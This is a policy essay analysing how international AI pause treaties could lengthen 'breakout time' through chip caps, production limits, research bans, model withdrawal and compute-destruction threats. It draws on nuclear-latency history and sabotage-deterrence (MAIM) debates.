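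A long pause would also make it hard to know how far a hidden project could get, because nobody would be doing frontier research openly. Some people have suggested that international authorities run a closely supervised project with as many chips as a hidden one might have, to see what it achieves. MIRI's researchers are undecided about this idea. The test would show how fast the real breakout time was shrinking, but the authorities might end up building the dangerous model themselves.

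## Ways to lengthen the interval and what they cost

Holder A, the paused developer in the worked example, has a breakout time of about three months, while the September proposal's target is two to three years. If governments closed that gap only by taking chips away, A could keep about 24,000 to 56,000 of its 500,000 H100e, depending on the exact target and on whether A's experiments slowed as much as its training. Few companies would accept such a cut, so governments would probably have to slow other stages as well.

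### Capping chips outside monitored sites

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100e at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues chose a limit that few individuals would reach, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cap would slow secret projects by leaving them fewer chips to train on, but it wouldn't slow A, whose chips are already at a known site.

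The gain in time could be large. Holder C, the secret project with 100,000 H100e at about ten sites, trains for about ten months in the middle case. If monitors found 90% of its chips, training on the rest would take more than eight years. To keep every site within the cap, C would have to spread its chips over 6,250 sites.

Whether a treaty could achieve this depends on how small a site inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a classification of enforcement methods, adds that the fewer chips a violation takes, the easier it is to divert enough in transit, though it doesn't identify a number at which tracking stops working altogether.

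The burden is modest. Universities and small firms with more chips than the cap allows might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would have 120 days to find and declare everything. They could instead declare sites above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. That would cover the fastest breakouts first, but it would give states longer to hide smaller sites.

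### Making fewer chips, or destroying them

The draft treaty would also let the United States and China limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Owners could replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. A production limit mainly stops breakout time from shrinking. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time would have stayed at 12 months with a fixed stock of chips, but it fell to 5.74 months over two years because both sides kept installing more.

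New chips are also easier to control. Barnett thinks tracking production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, because a few plants make virtually all advanced chips and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, nobody can currently build a hidden plant that makes frontier chips, and governments could halt production entirely in the worst case.

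The draft is stricter about sales of chip-making machines than about sales of chips, because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a plant can keep making chips for much longer. Scher and colleagues especially worry about a country that joins the treaty, builds a chip industry and then leaves.

A tight production limit would be expensive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment report that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, around 2 percent of US GDP. Companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. The companies would presumably lobby hard against a limit.

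Destroying the existing chips and the plants that make them would gain far more time, which Scher and colleagues estimate at a decade or more. That figure is a guess, because only months earlier Barnett and Scher had listed how long a country needs to make its own AI chips as an open research question.

Scrapping the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would destroy something like $2 trillion of value. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100 MW American data centre one year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 percent of its total value, which implies that such a site is worth roughly $10 billion. At the efficiency of recent chips, the 20 million H100e would need about 22 gigawatts, as much as 220 such sites. This estimate overstates the value of the older chips, but it leaves out the plants and everything people do with existing AI.

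Scher and colleagues aren't convinced that the extra time is worth the loss of all AI chips. Where inspectors can't verify how chips are used, their draft would have owners switch them off and monitors confirm that they stay off. This is cheaper than losing the chips and easier to reverse, but a cheater could also switch them back on.

The decade also depends on training methods not improving. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, matching Grok 4's training run would take about 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP after ten years, which 16 H100s could do in six days. The trend might not last that long, especially if researchers had few chips to experiment on. Still, a treaty that destroyed chips but left research unrestricted could lose much of the time it had gained.

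### Restricting research

A research ban lengthens the stage in which a holder learns methods and runs experiments, and it keeps the FLOP needed from falling. The draft would ban work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

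In the worked example, a year of threefold progress took about seven months off C's estimate but only about one month off A's and B's. An effective ban would preserve that much time in its first year and more in later years. Without a ban, the 16 H100e cap would have to fall to about one H100 within two and a half years to keep unmonitored clusters from becoming more capable. Eventually, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

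They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, which would give little warning, and about approaches to AI that need few chips. A ban would be hardest to enforce against these approaches, since a few researchers with common hardware might be able to pursue them.

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Each government would have to track researchers in neighbouring fields, and American and Chinese officials could interview them and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. An international centre set up in 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

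The AI Futures Project's plan would slow research into more efficient methods but wouldn't forbid researchers to share them. A critic objected that this leaves out the most effective way to slow AI progress, since most of it has come from researchers sharing their ideas openly. This is persuasive about the past, but companies now keep many of their best methods secret. A co-author of the plan replied that a ban on sharing would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he was open to one if governments wanted it and could limit the harm.

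### Withdrawing the strongest models

Destroying the strongest models, as the September proposal recommends, would force a cheat to start from a weaker one. The delay would be limited because the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the leaders, would stay available. In the worked example, deletion barely delays A, which could start from an open-weight model and still finish in a little over two months. If the dangerous model lies beyond today's frontier, the leader would have to redo perhaps several months of work, provided it hadn't kept a copy. Followers would also lose the chance to train on the strongest models' answers.

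If the best existing models were withdrawn, customers would lose access to them and developers would lose the money they had spent on them. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use and caps further training at about a seventh of the compute DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. Those terms are easier to accept, but they depend on inspectors noticing training runs above the cap.

### Lowering the permitted level

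The September proposal would also lower the permitted level whenever methods improved. In its example, someone leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient, and the authority orders companies to destroy the best permitted model, which is 20 percent more powerful than its predecessor. If a rogue developer published a model above the permitted level, the authority couldn't take it back, so it would reduce the number of chips each owner could hold.

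These cuts only restore breakout time lost to better methods, and they would have to continue for as long as methods improved. If methods improved threefold each year, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and about 10^22 after four, which is the level below which the draft now requires no permission.

Every cut would take away something people had come to rely on. In an emergency, the head of the draft treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, either the United States or China could block the change, and each would face pressure to block it if its companies had the most to lose.

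### Trading a weaker model for more chips

The September proposal gives an example of trading models against chips. A pause that permits GPT-6 and allows each owner N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits only Anthropic's Fable 5.0, a weaker model, but allows each owner 2N chips.

How much weaker the model has to be depends on what the extra chips speed up. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so doubling compute would raise the pace by about 41 percent. Training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. The table shows how many extra months of work the weaker model has to leave a cheat with 2N chips, counted at the pace of an owner with N chips.

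| Breakout time to preserve | Extra work if the rest is research | Extra work if the rest is training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 24 months | 10 months | 24 months |
| 36 months | 15 months | 36 months |

Fable 5.0 came out about three months before GPT-6. If that gap equals three months of work for an owner with N chips, and the remaining work is all research, the two versions of the pause are equivalent when the breakout time is about seven months. For them to match at the proposal's target of two to three years, the weaker model would have to be much further behind. Making it weaker than the best open-weight model would not help.

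The version with 2N chips would let owners serve more customers, though with a worse model. The version with N chips is easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't confirm that a company has deleted its best model.

### Letting compute grow

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives nearly the opposite advice. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* outlines the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them all in secure data centres that both sides audit. They would then let the stock grow.

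The reason is that AI still improves during the deal, and the plan is meant to draw that improvement from compute in monitored data centres, which secret projects can't easily copy, rather than from published methods, which they can use at once. By one estimate, if developers published all their code and methods, about two-thirds of the progress from methods would reach secret projects, compared with a tenth of the progress from training compute, which would leak through stolen weights. If progress came equally from the two, 38 percent would leak, the figure mentioned earlier. If it all came from compute, about 10 percent would. These numbers are guesses, but it seems right that progress from compute would leak less.

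Extra compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable text, which people can monitor, even if models that reasoned in an unreadable internal form needed less compute for the same result.

One contributor to the scenario prefers a version that heavily limits the chip supply, which would slow the improvement of methods. The contributor thinks this would add 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave fewer chips to race with if the deal failed.

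The main weakness of letting compute grow is that it shortens breakout time, as the plan acknowledges. In the scenario, the world has ten times as many H100e by the start of 2029 as it had at the end of 2025. With ten times its present stock, A would finish training in five days instead of 50. Its breakout time would fall from about three months to under two, most of it spent on restarting and experiments.

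Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the harm from a larger stock of compute depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without a deal. If a race was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up a hundredfold could hardly make things worse. If the risk was only 10 percent, because a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, the larger stock could raise it dramatically. Growth in compute should therefore matter most to people who are only moderately worried about AI.

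*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises two more concerns. A party that broke the deal could immediately use the efficient methods that the deal had banned, so breakout time would fall by more than an estimate based on chip count alone. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to race. These problems matter because the scenario's own team estimates about a 50% chance that the deal will fail or seriously weaken within ten years.

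### Data centres near the other side

The AI Futures Project's plan proposes a remedy called mutually assured compute destruction. New American data centres would be built in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Either side could destroy the other's chips if it accepted losing its own. If the deal collapsed, the owners could also destroy their own chips as they left, to stop the neighbouring power from seizing them.

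The data centres would be near the rival because, if they were far away, the owner might be able to defend them, the two sides might fight over them, or nobody might bother to destroy them. Each side would also keep a smaller reserve of chips, in proportion to the balance of power before the deal, so that neither would be left with nothing.

The plan could make a response work much faster. In the earlier example, governments took a month to agree on a response, which then took two weeks to work. Withholding the messages would remove most of the two weeks. It wouldn't shorten the month, and critics say the plan has no procedure for deciding on a response.

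Governments might also hesitate to carry out the threat. Based on Carnegie's figures, each gigawatt destroyed would cost about $100 billion, and the side that acted first would expect to lose its own data centres too. A government might therefore overlook a small or doubtful breach, which would let a cheat break the rules a little at a time.

The host countries are another weakness. Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient places and ignores their interests, and doubts that making data centres vulnerable would make the deal stable. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so American chips would have to pass through or over one of them. China could hold up replacement parts, or threaten to withhold its messages during an unrelated dispute.

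Even if the threat worked perfectly, the reserves would limit breakout time. If the American reserve were 500,000 H100e in one running data centre, its owner would be in A's position, with a breakout time of about three months or less. Moving new data centres abroad can keep their chips from shortening that time, but only a smaller reserve can lengthen it.

Scher and colleagues describe milder versions, such as switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, or licences that several countries would have to keep renewing. Their draft doesn't make any of these a condition of membership. It requires a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A country that left to race would be unlikely to comply, so the draft relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

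Licences look more credible than destruction, because a government could let them lapse over a suspected breach and restore them if the suspicion proved wrong. But the owner would have the chips and could try to break the locks. Scher and colleagues expect that developing locks that could withstand a capable state will take two to five years, and that fitting them to existing chips will take another year or two.

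## Whether holding latent AI capability brings influence or invites attack

A breakout time estimates how fast a holder of chips could train a dangerous model, but not whether the holder wants to or how other governments will respond. They might treat the holder more carefully, offer it concessions not to train such a model, or attack its data centres. No state seems to have bargained by threatening to train a dangerous model, so the best evidence comes from states with nuclear latency.

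### What latency did for nuclear states

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, compiled a database of countries that built plants able to refine uranium between 1939 and 2012, and compared them with countries that built nuclear weapons. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms*, a summary of his 2025 talk, latent states far outnumber nuclear-armed ones. Those that kept their programmes restrained tended to benefit. Their adversaries, for example, were more likely to adopt policies that suited them. States that actively pursued weapons often faced entrenched opposition, more regional instability and the risk of a preventive strike.

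In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann combines statistics with case studies and finds that nuclear latency strengthens deterrence and brings influence, but also triggers conflict and arms races.

The book's theory chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three challenges to deterring others with a weapon that hasn't been built, and three ways countries overcome them. Time is an obvious difficulty, because a country under attack today can't retaliate with a bomb it will finish next year. But an attacker that expects a long conflict has to consider the bomb it may face next year. A rival may also back down in a dispute if winning it would push the other side into building a bomb.

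The statistics can't fully separate the effect of latency from the effect of being a safe country. Germany and Japan have refrained from building nuclear weapons partly because the United States protects them, and that protection alone could explain why adversaries treat them with care.

Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, asks when a state can use latency to extract concessions. According to New Books Network's summary of his book *Leveraging Latency* (2023), a greater capacity to build weapons doesn't bring more leverage. A state that threatens to build a bomb unless it gets help has to convince the other side that it would build one if refused and would stop if it got what it wanted. A state with little capacity can't convince anyone that it could build the bomb, while a state that is weeks from a bomb can't convincingly promise to stop, because it could start again at any time.

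So there is a "sweet spot" between the two, which Volpe places around the ability to produce fissile material. In a 2017 article on the Carnegie Endowment's website, he finds this pattern in South Korea, Japan and North Korea. These are only three cases, and the same bargaining tactic failed for many other states.

South Korea has used the option of building nuclear weapons in dealing with its ally, the United States. In the early 1970s, after Washington withdrew a division of its troops, President Park Chung Hee started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. After the United States threatened to cut its support, South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976 and kept the alliance. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later the United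 States promised regular consultation on nuclear planning, and South Korea restated its promise not to build a bomb.

The 2023 exchange looks like the bargain Volpe describes, though North Korea's missile tests gave Washington its own reasons to agree. South Korea had no plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, so it had not reached Volpe's "sweet spot". An ally may respond to a shift in a country's politics as much as to its ability to make nuclear material.

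### Three attacks on nuclear programmes

Israel has attacked three nuclear programmes to stop an enemy from getting a bomb, the last time together with the United States.

| Country | Attack | What the attackers hit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June 1981 | A French-built research reactor that had not started up | Iraq began a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War |
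| Syria | September 2007 | An undeclared reactor under construction | Syria did not retaliate and doesn't seem to have rebuilt it |
| Iran | June 2025 | The main enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium |

Breakout time alone would not have predicted the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran. Iraq and Syria were years from a bomb, while Iran could have produced the material for one in about a week. Japan could probably make a weapon faster than Iraq or Syria could have, and no one has attacked its nuclear facilities. All three targets were long-standing enemies of Israel, and none had an ally willing to fight for it.

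The attacks also had different results. Syria's programme seems to have depended on one building, so destroying it was enough to stop the programme. Iraq still had its scientists and its reasons for wanting a bomb, and scholars still argue about whether the 1981 attack set back its effort to build one or made Iraq try harder. The attacks on Iran destroyed the centrifuges, which inspectors could have counted again, but outsiders lost track of the uranium.

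### What carries over to chips

Large data centres, like enrichment plants, are easy to see. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, predicts that armies will target clusters of data centres as they once targeted airfields and missile silos. It adds that an attacker could use cyberattacks, or exploit supply chains or local anger at the sites' use of power and water.

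In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted services across the region. Jabbour (2026), writing for the World Economic Forum, calls this the first time in modern conflict that large commercial data centres became explicit targets for physical attack. Iranian state media called the facilities "the enemy's technological infrastructure". Iran was already at war with the United States, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop a training run. The strikes show that a state will attack data centres during a war, but they are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war over them.

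Civilian use protects chips more than it protected reactors, because attacking a cloud company's data centre would harm customers in many countries, perhaps including the attacker's own. But it also makes restraint harder to prove, because the chips that serve customers can also train models. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, considers it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability, and the contest over it as industrial competition for inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This criticism applies less to breakout estimates than to arms-control treaties, because the estimates already count inputs.

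The institute also believes that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it catches up. Fuhrmann's restrained states benefited because others believed they were restrained, and a government that shares the institute's view would be slow to believe that about China.

Dependence on foreign suppliers lowers the risk of attack, because a supplier that can withhold chips, parts or software has less need to use force. Suppliers can also use that power in unrelated disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that weaker states could lose access to data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A state like holder B, which hosts chips for foreign firms, therefore has little to bargain with. It could threaten to seize the site, but the middle estimate of 20 months leaves its suppliers plenty of time to cut it off.

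Volpe's sweet spot is harder to find for AI. Fissile material provides a physical boundary that both sides can recognise, but no stage of AI training provides a comparable one. Holder A, with its three months, would struggle to reassure others, while B would struggle to frighten them. A threat to train a dangerous model may also be less believable than a threat to build a bomb, because the model could harm its owner as soon as it existed.

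The biggest difference from a nuclear breakout is that an AI breakout has no clear moment of success. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles from the air. It argues that governments probably couldn't judge a rival's AI that well, citing the shock when DeepSeek turned out to be close behind American companies. A government that can't tell whether its rival has succeeded could attack too late, or attack a rival that was nowhere near success.

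### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that fear of sabotage could deter states from aggressive bids to dominate through AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage such a project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. They think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position, and that governments should make it more stable.

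The proposal amounts to a plan for responding to an open or secret breakout without a treaty, but its supporters also think it could lead to something like one. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) says states could use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency about each other's AI projects. It recommends treating advanced chips like fissile material, with cameras, inspections and ownership records.

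Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, using a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. The claims are that:

- China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless;
- China would then attack and delay the American project by at least six months;
- the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

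Delaney gives these claims chances of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Their product is about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which is a large risk to accept for a 25 percent chance of slowing AI.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that a country behind in AI would be powerless. He argues that China could probably steal the leader's model weights, and that a state could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate even against a rival with better AI. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have little reason to attack.

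Rivals would also have trouble deciding when to attack, because a leader can add chips and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that no single step seems worth a war. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. No rule specifies exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is still careful. An attacker could also show where its limits are by starting with cyberattacks and escalating slowly. This is a fair reply if AI progress takes years, but it doesn't help much against a holder like A, which could finish in one to three months, because there would be no time for a slow series of warnings.

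China may also fear retaliation too much to attack. Strikes on another country's civilian AI projects would break current norms, but Delaney notes that strategic thinking can change quickly. The idea of mutual nuclear destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. American officials might assume China was bluffing, but Delaney thinks China could show it was serious by escalating gradually.

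The sabotage might not work either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better methods and better chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, and that developers will harden their projects against hackers and saboteurs. Deterrence would then rest on missiles alone, which could lead to nuclear war. Delaney thinks this is some way off, because chips are now concentrated in a few places and hardening them would take a lot of time and money.

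MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that MAIM as proposed is unlikely to be effective or stable. It depends on rivals being able to recognise when AI progress reaches some level, and on an attack at that point preventing smarter AI from being built. MIRI's own draft treaty keeps force as a last resort, but MIRI doubts that threats work without agreed limits and the means to check them.

### How much delay destruction would buy

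A simulation published in 2026 estimates how far attacks on chips would set back the United States or China. It sets targets in effective FLOP, which count better methods as extra computing. If new methods halve the compute a model needs, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27 effective FLOP. The targets correspond to the amounts at which the AI Futures Project expects first an AI researcher better than any human and then superintelligence.

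The simulation takes global chip growth from a published forecast and gives China 9 percent of the world's compute by the time of the attack. It uses the AI Futures Project's model of how methods improve as compute grows. It also assumes that the country under attack keeps racing, and that its government pays for new data centres if investors are too frightened to.

| What the attackers destroy | Effect on progress |
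|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of the country's chips, once | Very little delay |
| The plants that make and package advanced chips | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both together | A similar peak delay that fades more slowly with a later attack |
| Both, then 90 percent of new chips every month | Much more delay |

The simulation suggests that an attack would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years across the scenarios. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

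Destroying 90 percent of a country's chips would have little lasting effect because the country would be installing new ones quickly. World capacity recently grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If a country's stock were growing at that rate and the attack spared its suppliers, the stock would return to its old level in eight months. A year after the attack, it would be about five months behind where it would otherwise have been.

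The government could also give the surviving chips to one developer. The simulation assumes that the developer gets 90 percent of them and stops serving customers, who had been using 37 percent of its chips. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14 million H100e, and OpenAI was using 1.7 million. If customers used 37 percent of OpenAI's chips, about 1.1 million would be left for research. After an attack that destroyed 90 percent of American chips, the same policy would give OpenAI about 1.3 million, all for research. That is more research compute than it would have had before the attack, although the surviving chips would probably be at scattered sites and so less useful for a main training run.

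The simulation probably understates the effect of an attack during a pause, because the attacked country couldn't replace its losses quickly if a treaty had capped chip production. If Holder A lost 90 percent of its chips and got none from elsewhere, it would need about 16 months instead of 50 days to train its model. The results also depend on AI speeding up its own development. If progress depends more on compute than the AI Futures Project thinks, destroying chips would delay progress longer.

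An attacker would have to weigh those gains against the difficulty and danger of hitting several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country. China would find this much harder than the United States would, because it would have more targets to hit and its military is less able to reach them. China would also lose some of its own chip supply if it attacked the plants that make Nvidia's chips. The best time to attack the plants is early, when there is the least evidence that an attack is necessary. The attacked country would probably move its research into protected military sites, where outsiders would find it harder to see whether the work was being done carefully.

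### When a short breakout time is dangerous

A rival deciding whether to attack has to consider two chances:

*chance of a successful breakout = chance the holder tries × chance others respond too late*

Breakout time directly affects the second probability but gives little information about the first. Suppose others respond too late 20 percent of the time if a breakout takes two years, and 90 percent if it takes one month. The whole example, including these figures, is invented.

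| Chance the holder tries | Success if breakout takes two years | Success if it takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 8% | 36% |

If an attack would harm the attacker a quarter as much as a rival's successful breakout would, and would reliably prevent that breakout, attacking is worthwhile once the chance of a successful breakout exceeds 25 percent. In this example, that happens only when breakout takes one month and the holder has a 40 percent chance of attempting it. If the attack only delays the breakout, and so avoids half of the expected harm, the threshold rises to 50 percent, which no case in the example reaches.

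Japan belongs in the top row, since few governments think it will try to build a bomb. Its short breakout time has some of the benefits that Fuhrmann describes, because an enemy that threatened Japan badly enough might push it into building one. A holder of AI chips could be in a similar position if it let inspectors in, depended on foreign suppliers and had little to gain from a dangerous model. Two rivals with equally short breakout times might also be fairly safe from attack by each other, since each could restart its own programme if the other cheated.

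The danger is greatest when only one side has a short breakout time and the first to succeed would win decisively. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) reports a similar argument. If AI brings gradual benefits, a country that is behind loses more by fighting than by staying behind. If the benefits arrive abruptly, it may have to choose between attacking soon and accepting permanent inferiority. The article adds that there is no established measure of "compute mobilization latency", which is close to what a breakout estimate measures.

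Publishing such an estimate could calm a rival that had imagined something worse, or alarm one that hadn't thought about it. A falling estimate is particularly risky. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time more than halved during the pause, though neither side broke a rule. A leader that expected this fall and distrusted the follower would have a reason to attack early in the pause instead of waiting for proof.
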